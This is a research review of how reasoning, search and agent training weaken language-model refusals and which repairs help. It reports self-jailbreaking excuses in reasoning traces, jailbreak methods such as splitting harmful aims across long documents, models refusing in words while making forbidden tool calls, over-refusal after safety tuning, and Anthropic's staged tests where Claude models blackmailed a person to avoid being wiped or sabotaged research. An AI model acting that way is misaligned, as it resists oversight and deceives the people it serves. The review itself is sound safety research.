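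In 102 traces that the researchers labelled by hand, a self-jailbreaking sentence, in which the model makes an excuse for complying, raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. The model then rewrote each of these sentences, from the same preceding text, until it no longer contained an excuse. The rewritten sentences changed compliance by only −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1, so the excuse itself caused the shift, not the added length. Treating the request as hypothetical raised compliance most (by 4.4), while assuming good intentions lowered perceived harm most (by 4.1).

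That comparison measured internal scores, not final answers. In a second experiment, Yong and Bach artificially strengthened the perceived-harm signal just after an excuse, and s1.1-7B refused more often. The model can evidently still refuse at that point, but the experiment doesn't establish that the excuse causes the model to comply without this intervention.

### Fifty safety examples

Yong and Bach then retrained s1.1-7B from the same Qwen instruct model, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples. Each safety example contains reasoning about a request in light of a written safety policy. The unsafe rate on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the model did as well as before on maths and science. With a Llama model, the same method reduced the unsafe rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

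Three common jailbreak techniques raised the retrained Qwen model's unsafe rate to between 14% and 17%, and the model gave unsafe answers to 19.7% of a separate set of jailbreak prompts. Using the full collection of about 1,000 safety examples gave a similar result on that set, probably because the collection contains only plainly worded harmful requests.

About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still had a self-jailbreaking sentence in the trace, so such a sentence is not enough to make a model comply. The retrained model's compliance score was lower than s1.1-7B's, which suggests that training on the 50 examples worked mainly by making the model less ready to help, and much less by stopping the self-jailbreaking.

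The 50 examples were in the mix from the start, so the result shows that they prevented the loss of refusals, not that they can reverse it. The main results also leave out over-refusal, which could be a serious problem. When Ri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the full collection, its unsafe rate fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but its over-refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 45.5%.

### The refusal cliff

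Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked refusal through the trace with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. It estimates the probability of refusal as

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples, using the hidden state in the last layer at the final token. It was more than 95% accurate on examples it had not seen.

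Yin and colleagues then applied the probe at every token of the reasoning traces. In poorly aligned models, including two of DeepSeek's distilled ones, the refusal score rose, levelled off at about the height found in safer models, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens. Those tokens are fixed markers that end the reasoning section just before the answer. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning had little or no drop. The researchers conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse for most of the trace and that something suppresses this intention at the end.

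To test this, Yin and colleagues looked for attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, whose output at the cliff worked against refusal. Disabling a small share of them brought the unsafe rate below 10%, which shows that these heads contribute to the unsafe answers. However, they warn that such interventions can damage a model's other abilities.

In the probe's training data, all the refusals came from harmful requests and all the normal responses came from ordinary conversations. The probe could therefore score well by detecting harmful topics, whether or not the model was going to refuse. The long plateau may show that the model still recognises harm without showing much about whether it was going to refuse.

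Cao and colleagues found a similar drop in models that had no reasoning trace. They trained probes on the safety-tuned models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged after fine-tuning. At the end of the request, all 138 fine-tuned models kept at least 97% of the original separation between the two. At the last token before the answer, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had drifted furthest toward the harmless side.

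So the signal fades when the model starts its answer, whether or not it has reasoned at length first. The cliff therefore looks more like a general effect of fine-tuning than a flaw specific to reasoning models, though Cao and colleagues don't claim that the fading causes the compliance.

Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose safety training data. For each of about 40,000 examples, they subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score during the reasoning. They then fine-tuned two distilled models on the 700 examples with the largest drops. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the unsafe rate fell from 32.0% to 5.0% for the Llama-based model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the Qwen-based one. Training on all the examples lowered the rates slightly further, to 2.5% and 1.0%, but scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 1.0 and 1.8 points more than they did with the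 700.

It is unclear how much the selection method contributed to the result with only 700 examples, because the comparison has no model trained on 700 examples picked at random. Yong and Bach picked their 50 examples at random and still got a large effect.

### When the model decides

Two studies examined how early in the trace the outcome is settled. In one, Ri and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the hidden state at the first token of the trace whether the model would finally refuse or comply. Across four open reasoning models, the probe was right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and compliance weighted equally. The first word of the trace barely predicted the outcome, so the information was in the hidden state rather than the text.

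Ri and colleagues also cut traces off after the first fifth and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. The eight answers mostly agreed. This doesn't prove that the rest of the trace would have changed nothing, but a sentence-level test also suggests that later reasoning often has little effect. Between 15% and 34% of traces shifted from leaning toward refusal to leaning toward compliance, or the reverse, and 71% to 92% of those shifts had no significant effect on the answer. Ri and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent deliberation justifies an outcome the model was already likely to reach.

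*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports something similar in frontier models. The models' reasoning rarely turned harmful, but when it did, their final answers tended to become more harmful too.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, give the reasoning trace a larger role in whether a model complies. They generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and sampled five answers from each trace. In all four models tested, answers from the same trace agreed much more than answers from different traces for the same prompt. This suggests that for some prompts, the model could still either comply or refuse until it starts to reason.

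The researchers examined 32 such prompts in each of two models. In DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, the first sentence of the trace often determined whether the model complied. The model complied almost fully in 15 attempts when a trace about identity theft opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused every time when it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The same two openings had nearly the same effects on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose safety training used its reasoning, the outcome was determined more gradually.

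The difference in prompts helps reconcile the two studies. Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad set of prompts, most of which have a predictable outcome, while Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts that could go either way.

An early decision is harder to reconcile with a refusal intention that lasts until the end of the trace. The two studies tested partly different models, since Yin and colleagues found cliffs in two of DeepSeek's distilled models, which Ri and colleagues did not test. But if the cliff probe mostly detects harmful topics, the findings don't conflict, because the model could recognise the harm throughout a trace whose outcome was fixed near the beginning.

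### Penalising drift along a safety direction

If reasoning training moves a model's hidden states away from refusal, a developer could try to stop that movement during training. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* tests this on Qwen2.5 instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers paired 520 harmful prompts with a refusal and with the start of a compliant reply, and took the average difference between the hidden states as a safety direction *s* for each layer. As training changes a layer's hidden state from h(old) to h(new), the drift is

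d = (h(new) − h(old)) · s.

The training objective then becomes

loss = usual SFT loss + 0.5 × average of d² over the chosen layers.

Squaring *d* penalises movement either way along *s*. The model can still change in every other direction, where most of the change from reasoning training took place.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models fulfilled and the percentage of questions they answered correctly in a science test (GPQA) and a maths competition (AIME 2024).

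| Model and test | Original | Reasoning SFT | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, harmful requests fulfilled | 10.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 |
| 7B, harmful requests fulfilled | 13.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| 3B, science | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| 7B, science | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| 3B, maths | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 7B, maths | 10.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |

The penalty restored safety to its original level at both sizes, but was less successful at preserving what the reasoning data taught, since the smaller model ended up slightly below its starting point on both of these tests. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty worked partly by making the model reason at length less often, which is safer but works against the purpose of the training. The smaller model also needed the penalty on 14 layers. With the penalty on only seven, the drift persisted in later layers and safety did not recover.

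The original problem is also less widespread than Yong and Bach's results suggest. Training on the same reasoning data did not reduce safety while preserving reasoning ability in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Nor did training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a different maths dataset produce this pattern.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) applies a related idea, preserving the internal structure behind refusals, to models fine-tuned on grade-school maths. It kept Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a small Gemma model much safer than ordinary fine-tuning did. Ordinary fine-tuning on that dataset substantially weakened the Llama model's refusals in this paper but left them intact in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so the effect must depend heavily on details of the training or testing.

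### Forgetting, suppression or habit?

The studies agree that these models can still recognise harm. In the safety-direction experiments, a probe for harmful requests was 98% accurate after reasoning training, while a probe for the model's decision to refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The model could have lost the link between recognising harm and refusing.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Thinking Backfires* that learning to reason overwrites parts of the network that refusals also need. When they switched off the neurons most closely tied to refusal, harmful answers rose by 13 points and maths accuracy fell by 18. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered harmful answers by 2 points and maths accuracy by 7. The overlap is real, but it may only mean that both skills rely on neurons with a more general use.

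As a control, Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned models to copy passages from the same maths text instead of solving problems. Harmful answers barely changed (−0.05 points), whereas training on the worked reasoning raised them by 5.27 points. The increase therefore depends on what the model learns to do with the maths text, not on mere exposure to it.

That result fits the habit explanation, which In and colleagues state most directly. Reasoning traces for maths and code restate the problem and then solve it, with no step that checks whether it should be solved. A model trained on thousands of them may treat a request for a phishing message the same way. The two identity-theft openings are consistent with this, because the one that led to compliance sounds like the start of a maths solution. But another opening, "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone", mostly led the Llama model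 to refuse, so the wording alone doesn't determine whether a model complies.

A second experiment by Yan and colleagues supports the idea that the style of reasoning matters. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite maths traces into two sets of similar length, one with shortcuts added, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and one with shortcuts removed. Harmful answers increased in all eight models trained on the traces with shortcuts, but fell in five of the eight trained on those without.

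Habit looks like the best explanation for models that learned by copying traces. It explains why the compliance score is already high before the trace begins, and why the model can comply without making excuses. It also fits Cao and colleagues' finding that general instruction data, in which the model nearly always does what the user asks, weakens refusals more than maths problems do. Suppression is harder to judge because the main evidence for it comes from a probe that may not distinguish recognising harm from intending to refuse.

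Better experiments could separate the three:

- **Turn the reasoning off.** If a habit of solving problems in the trace is to blame, refusals should largely return when the model answers directly. If the model has forgotten the link between harm and refusal, they should not.
- **Train a better probe.** Its examples should include harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting a harmful topic. If its score still stays high through the trace and drops at the end, the case for suppression becomes much stronger.
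- **Compare how fast refusals come back.** Researchers could give the same 50 safety examples to a reasoning model that used to refuse and to one that never had safety tuning. If the first learns to refuse much faster, its old refusals were still there in some form. If both learn equally fast, the examples are teaching refusal from scratch, and a quick repair is no evidence that anything survived.

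## Do refusals learned in chat carry over to skills trained later?

Refusals learned in chat carry over only partly to searching, using tools and working out what a long document implies. Models often use a tool to carry out a request they refuse in conversation, and some refuse in words while making the harmful tool call. Most of the evidence comes from comparing one model in two settings, which can show that refusals don't extend to a new skill but not whether training in that skill weakened them. Two studies tested models before and after training in a new skill, and both found that the training also weakened existing refusals somewhat.

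### Search training

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues trained four instruct models to answer harmless factual questions with a search engine. Three were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the fourth was a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The reward depended on giving exactly the right answer in the right format. The researchers sent the models harmful requests before and after this training. A judge model scored how firmly each model refused, how safe its whole response was and how safe each search query was, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

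In ordinary use, refusal was almost unchanged after training, so a standard refusal test would have found no damage. Scores went from 92.5 to 91.8 for Qwen and from 97.1 to 96.2 for Llama. Qwen often turned a harmful request into a harmless search. When asked how to launder money, for example, it looked up the consequences of money laundering.

The result changed when the researchers led the models to search before they could refuse. Query safety was then up to 68.6% lower in the search-trained Qwen models than in the instruct models, and up to 69.6% lower in Llama. In the money-laundering example, the instruct model ran a safe search and stopped, while the search-trained model ran three harmful searches, each about a different step of the crime.

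This is erosion, because the same models searched more safely before the training. But there was also a coverage gap from the start. The trigger lowered the instruct models' scores too. In a further test on 271 requests, the instruct models' queries scored an average of only 36.1 out of 100 for Qwen and 27.6 for Llama. Even without the trigger, the search-trained Llama model issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it could search the web, despite its high refusal score.

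The reward favored this change because a query that closely repeats the question is likely to find the passage with the answer, while one that shifts to the legal or ethical side is not. Every training question was harmless, so repeating it did no harm. Over 200 training steps, Yang and colleagues found that the models' answers became more accurate as their queries under the trigger became less safe. GRPO did more damage than PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. The researchers suspect this is because GRPO gives equal credit to every token in a successful attempt, including those in the query.

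To explain why refusals survived, they looked for directions in the instruct models' hidden states at the point where a search begins, subtracting averages as other researchers had done for compliance. Pushing the models along the best of these directions raised query safety from 36.1 to 64.5 for Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 for Llama. Pushing them along the refusal direction mainly changed the wording of refusals and had little effect on the queries.

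In Qwen, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so training could move the model far along one without moving it much along the other. By step 200, the models' hidden states lay about 2.5 times as far toward the harmful end of the search direction as they had before training. The researchers found Qwen's search direction by comparing the same harmful requests with and without the trigger, so it may partly reflect the presence of the trigger, not just the harmfulness of the query.

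The repair adds a penalty to the reward:

r = r(task) − λ · max(0, h · d).

Here r(task) is the reward for a correct answer, *d* is the direction toward harmful queries, and *h* is the hidden state at the start of the search, computed by a frozen copy of the instruct model. Both *h* and *d* are scaled to length 1. If *h* points away from harmful queries, the penalty is zero. Otherwise the penalty grows with the overlap between *h* and *d*. λ sets the penalty's strength and was 16 in the main results.

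The penalty brought query safety back to the instruct models' level with little loss of accuracy, whereas a penalty on a random direction had no effect. The first penalty added only 0.3% to the compute used in each step. It needed no harmful training examples, because about a tenth of the queries for harmless questions already fell slightly on the harmful side.

Yang and colleagues tested the repair only against the trigger they had used to find the problem, so an attacker who knew about the penalty might get around it. The repair also restores only the safety lost in later training, so if the instruct models already wrote unsafe queries, that problem would remain.

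*SafeSearch* (2025) addresses the gap more directly by including harmful requests in the search training and scoring each search query as well as the final response. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way searched in response to only 4.9% to 21.8% of harmful prompts, depending on the test set. Some of its safety must therefore come from not searching, which is reasonable for requests it should refuse.

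### Agents trained on web and code tasks

Agents can also learn by imitation. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned instruct models on harmless examples of web browsing or coding. The table shows what share of harmful web tasks each model completed and what share it refused.

| Model | Completed before (%) | Completed after (%) | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) |
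|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 61.9 | 31.8 | 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 27.0 | 54.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | 57.1 | 3.2 | 12.7 |

Llama's refusals clearly eroded. The other two models completed far more harmful tasks after training, even though they also refused slightly more. Before training, there were more than 80% of tasks that Qwen neither completed nor refused, presumably because it tried and failed. Much of the increase in harm therefore looks like the result of greater skill rather than lost caution. The counts are small, however. The percentages fit a set of 63 tasks, which would mean Qwen refused two before training and eight after.

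Hahm and colleagues found that all five models they tested refused fewer harmful coding tasks after training. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 40.1% to 37.0%. Web and code training can therefore reduce refusals, but the number of harmful tasks completed is a poor measure of that reduction because it also rises as the agent becomes more competent.

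### Training refusals in text and testing them on tools

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) directly tested whether chat refusals carry over by training seven open instruct models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to refuse in text and checking whether they then made fewer harmful tool calls. The only tool fetched a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a relevant page, and the researchers recorded whether the model fetched it.

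They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of these examples contained a tool call, and the harmful requests did not overlap with those in the test. After this training, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

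Refusals can therefore carry over to a tool that the safety examples never mention, but the transfer was incomplete. Before the training, these three models made calls for 70% to 90% of the harmful requests. Afterward, Llama still made calls for roughly 51% of them, and the other two for just under 30%.

The other four models did not give clear results. The smallest Llama made fewer harmful calls but fetched the page for only 80.7% of harmless requests. Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and one run per model, so a better recipe might have worked for more of them. The experiment shows a coverage gap that text refusals can partly close in some models.

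A second experiment also found only a weak link between written refusals and harmful tool calls. The researchers shifted the models' hidden states along a direction for written refusal and compared the effect with a shift along a random direction. Harmful calls fell by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo but rose by 11.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B.

Counting tool calls misses any harm a model does without the tool. Mistral-7B originally fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but when it made no call, 64.5% of its responses were still harmful.

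### Refusing in words while making the call

Nawal and colleagues found that 33.6% of the harmful calls they recorded before the refusal training came with a written refusal in the same turn. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had already found this mismatch in six of the leading commercial and open models of early 2026. They gave each model simulated tools for areas such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, then asked for data it should not retrieve. Most of the requests used a jailbreak. They used software to detect forbidden calls and checked separately for a refusal in the final message.

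All six models sometimes refused in the final message after making a forbidden call. This happened in 219 runs (about 5%) even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. The worst result came from GPT-5.2 when the instructions encouraged tool use. Of its 266 final-message refusals, 211 (79.3%) followed at least one forbidden call, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

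Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the tool call as simultaneous, but they scored only the message written after all the calls had finished. Some models may have fetched the records, seen that they were sensitive and then declined to share them. That is less alarming than a model that refuses a request while carrying it out, but refusing afterward does little good if the call itself deletes a file or sends a payment.

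Differences between the models also partly reflect how often they used tools. With neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

Blocking the forbidden calls reduced the personal data in the models' final messages, but the models didn't attempt noticeably fewer of these calls. A developer can therefore use outside controls to limit the damage even though the model still attempts forbidden calls.

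### The same request with and without tools

Cartagena and Teixeira always gave the models tools, so their results can't show how much difference the tools made. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares five open models in chat and with tools, using 384 harmful requests. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, between 11% (for Command-R-7B) and 54% (for Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when tools were available. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since even in chat a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time.

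In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of having tools from the effect of being told to use them. They tested eight open instruct models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks with matching tools. Every model refused less often when told to act than in chat, with drops of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, refusing 94.1% of the tasks in chat, 39.5% when it could see the tools but was told to answer in prose, and 9.6% when told to act.

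In every model, part of the drop in refusals appeared as soon as the tools were visible. Instructions to act like an agent, given without tools, had little consistent effect. Refusal rates in chat were poor predictors of refusal rates with tools. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B both refused about 95% of the tasks in chat, but with tools they refused 29.5% and 67.3%, respectively.

The models could still recognise harm when they had tools. A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat also worked well on the tool versions, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But with tools, the models refused mainly the requests that registered as most harmful, whereas in chat they refused even those that registered as only mildly harmful. Other researchers found a similar pattern after fine-tuning on harmless data, when models still recognised harm but no longer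 refused.

Both studies keep the model's weights fixed and change only the setting, so they show coverage gaps. They can't rule out that tool training had weakened refusals that used to work with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues say they cannot tell which training stage is responsible. To find out, researchers would need the developer's training data and checkpoints. Anthropic, which had its own data, found that Claude 4's safety training had lacked tool use.

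### Image models that use tools

In the studies above, the tool call could itself be the harmful act or fetch material for it. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested tools that only help a model examine a picture, for example by zooming in or reading text. In a typical request, the user provides a picture of someone picking a pocket and asks how to do it. The harmful response is an ordinary written answer, which safety training in chat should cover.

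All 11 models refused less often on all three sets of requests when they could use the tools. On average, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. The increase ranged from 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. In a separate test, Google's own tool-using version of Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 48.2% of requests, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version.

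This is also a coverage gap, and it is surprising because the tools add no new way of doing harm. Their output doesn't seem to cause the failures either. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture unchanged, the failure rate was almost the same (34.2%, against 34.0% with the real tool).

They suggest that the harmful request gets buried as tool results pile up. Models more often failed to refuse after more tool calls, even on requests that the same model had refused without tools. That pattern alone is weak evidence, because a model that has decided to help will make more calls. In a stronger test, they repeated the request and picture just before the final answer, which lowered the failure rate in every model. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because a reminder might also make models more careful without tools.

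The tools also changed how models began their refusals. Without tools, they usually opened with the refusal itself or a safety concern. With tools, they began 52.3% of refusals by describing the picture.

### Making refusal an action

If an agent fails to refuse because it learned to refuse only in text, one remedy is to make refusal an action it can take. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a training method based on this idea. At each step, the model writes a plan and may write a safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer or calls a refusal tool that ends the task and records a reason.

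The researchers trained four open models with GRPO on about 2,000 harmful and harmless agent tasks. For each task, the model made four attempts, and a judge model compared every pair. An attempt earned 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie. Labelling each attempt acceptable or unacceptable instead would have taught the model nothing whenever all four got the same label. Smaller terms in the reward encouraged correct formatting and discouraged long responses.

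The table gives the results on AgentHarm, which MOSAIC's training did not include. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model got with harmful tasks.

| Model | Harm score, before → after | Harmful tasks refused (%) | Harmless tasks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 |
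| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98 → 98 | 34 → 39 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0 → 92 | 0 → 19 |
| GPT-5, instructions only | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0 → 91 | 0 → 24 |

Only Qwen2.5-7B became much safer. Agarwal and colleagues trained it six more times with the same settings, and its refusal of harmful tasks varied from 75% to 94%. Its harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, always below the 0.18 it scored before this training, so the reduction in harm looks real even if its size is uncertain. Phi-4, which had often refused harmless tasks, did so much less after training but also became less safe.

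The last two rows involve no training. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the MOSAIC instructions and the refusal tool, and both went from refusing no harmful tasks to refusing more than 90%. These models could already refuse, but they didn't do so in the usual agent set-up. This coverage gap is fairly shallow, since a developer can partly close it without changing the model, although the model then also refuses about a fifth of harmless tasks. The researchers added the instructions and the tool together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

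When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the refusal tool but without the separate safety check, the model refused only 59% of harmful tasks, fewer than before training.

### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

So far, the harmful request has been stated outright. A model that reads long documents may have to infer what someone wants from details in different places. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested whether 15 models would still refuse. They split each of 100 harmful requests into pieces, none of which stated the whole aim. They scattered the pieces through the text of a book and ended with a neutral question. As a control, they put the original request in the book in one piece.

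The table shows the average percentage of safe responses.

| How the aim appears | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Two pieces to combine | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| A chain of three pieces | 54 | 43 | 41 |
| Four pieces with a link to infer | 52 | 40 | 40 |

Most of the drop appears before any book text is added, so the main problem is having to infer the aim, and the added length makes it worse. The true failure rates are probably higher than these figures, because only responses that received the judge's worst score counted as unsafe, and partial help counted as safe.

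With 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 75–82% of the divided requests, compared with 2–14% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash also had the lowest rate of safe responses when the request was stated outright, at 55%.

Trouble putting the pieces together doesn't explain the failures. When Fu and colleagues split harmless requests the same way, the open model GPT-oss-20b worked out the aim at least 95% of the time. Yet with the hardest structure and the longest text, it responded safely to only 40% of harmful requests.

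Dividing a harmful request into parts exposes another coverage gap, since the same model refuses the same aim when it is stated. Here the model can fail to recognise the harm, whereas other models recognise it and comply anyway. Fu and colleagues classified GPT-oss-20b's reasoning traces on divided requests with 16,000 tokens of text. On its lowest reasoning setting, the model failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of cases and gave a warning but complied in another 20.3%. On the highest setting, those figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%.

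More reasoning also made the larger GPT-oss-120b safer. With 64,000 tokens of text, its share of safe responses rose from 12% on the lowest reasoning setting to 63% on the highest. This contrasts with the Qwen3 models that became less safe when they reasoned before answering. The requests to those models were plainly harmful, so reasoning wasn't needed to uncover a hidden aim and may have mainly produced justifications for helping.

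Safety training made reasoning models respond safely to more divided requests, but it also made them refuse many more harmless ones. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-tuned versions of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SafePath and STAR-1. The original model responded safely to 34.2% of the divided requests, compared with 82.3% for SafePath and 55.0% for STAR-1. But refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 1.6% to 41.2% for SafePath and 36.4% for STAR-1. Some of the improvement on divided requests may therefore come from refusing anything that sounds suspicious, rather than from better recognizing what the pieces request when combined.

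## What did Anthropic learn from safety training that left out tool use?

Anthropic found that safety training in chat had not prepared its Claude 4 models to behave well when they used tools. It also found that more chat data could fix much of the problem, as long as the responses explained why an action was right or wrong. The evidence for this fix is stronger than the evidence about what caused the problem.

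### Blackmail in staged tests

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic investigated the failure. In the tests, a model works in a fictional organisation and is tempted to do harm. In one test, the model is instructed to serve American interests. While reading email, it learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. In two other tests, the model could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

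Models from several developers failed tests of this kind. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's companion post *Teaching Claude why*.

These tests measure how the model behaves on its own initiative, when nobody asks it to do anything harmful, so a model could pass them all and still carry out a user's harmful tool request.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was RLHF on chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues say this was enough when people used the models mostly for chat.

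### Three explanations

The researchers considered three possible causes:

1. **Faulty safety rewards.** The safety training itself had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. **Spillover from capability training.** Training in other skills had generalised badly.
3. **Gaps in safety training.** The model had never properly learned how to behave in such situations.

Anthropic's researchers now think the third possible cause is largely responsible. One piece of evidence comes from a smaller model, on which they ran a scaled-down version of the post-training that focused on safety data. The rate of harmful actions fell slightly and levelled off early, whereas faulty rewards should have raised it. A small, early improvement would be expected if the model could learn little from the data about these situations.

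In a second experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed the safety data directly. In the original reinforcement learning environments, a user mostly made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, and the model had few or no standing instructions. The researchers added tool definitions to some of these environments and made the standing instructions longer and more varied. They kept the user's message the same, and the tools were never useful for answering it.

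Models trained on a mix that included the altered environments improved faster on the staged tests, even though they never had to use a tool in training. This supports the gap explanation, but not very strongly. The researchers call the reduction substantial in their introduction but "small but significant" in their results. They also changed the tools and the instructions together, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement.

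### Good reasons worked better than good examples

Anthropic first tried training on scenarios very similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI's work. The researchers collected about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the unethical option and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of harmful actions across the three staged tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

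Using Anthropic's RLHF preference model to select the responses worked even less well. The researchers believe this model was poorly calibrated about the right behaviour in such situations. If so, the first and third explanations overlap, because a reward model with a gap in its training will also give faulty rewards.

Next, they told the model to consider its ethical obligations while it generated the training responses, then removed those instructions before training on the responses. The model had resisted the temptation in the earlier examples too, but the new responses more often included its reasons. The rate of harmful actions fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of 85 million tokens.

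In the most efficient dataset, a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice in an ordinary chat. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences do more without human approval. Claude suggests ways to respond faster but declines to pick a threshold, because the people responsible for the grid should make that decision. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near copies of the test.

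Claude rewrote every response in the advice data to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewriting, the data helped little. The table compares the main versions.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful actions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Near copies, ordinary responses | 15 |
| Near copies, responses with ethical reasons | about 3 |
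| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1 |
| Advice in chat, before the final rewriting | 19 |
| Advice in chat, after the final rewriting | about 1 |

The quality of the responses in the training data mattered much more than whether the situations resembled the test. Near copies of the test situations with ordinary responses worked only slightly better than advice data that hadn't been rewritten. Both kinds of data worked well once the responses gave good reasons.

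The advice data also improved the model's results on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour, while training on near copies did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near copies, reached a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training a model on a test can therefore make the test useless for detecting the underlying problem without fixing that problem.

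Extended thinking was off in all these datasets, so the reasons that helped were explanations in the visible response, not reasoning traces. The experiments therefore don't show how well the repair would work if the model learned it from long reasoning traces, or whether it would last if the model later received a lot of reasoning training.

### What a model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues also hypothesize that when safety training gives a model too little guidance, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. The blackmail test reads like the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on a lot of science fiction may continue it the way such stories usually go.

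One test of this idea changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often under other names than when it was called Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so keeping it in character would not have been enough to prevent the misbehaviour.

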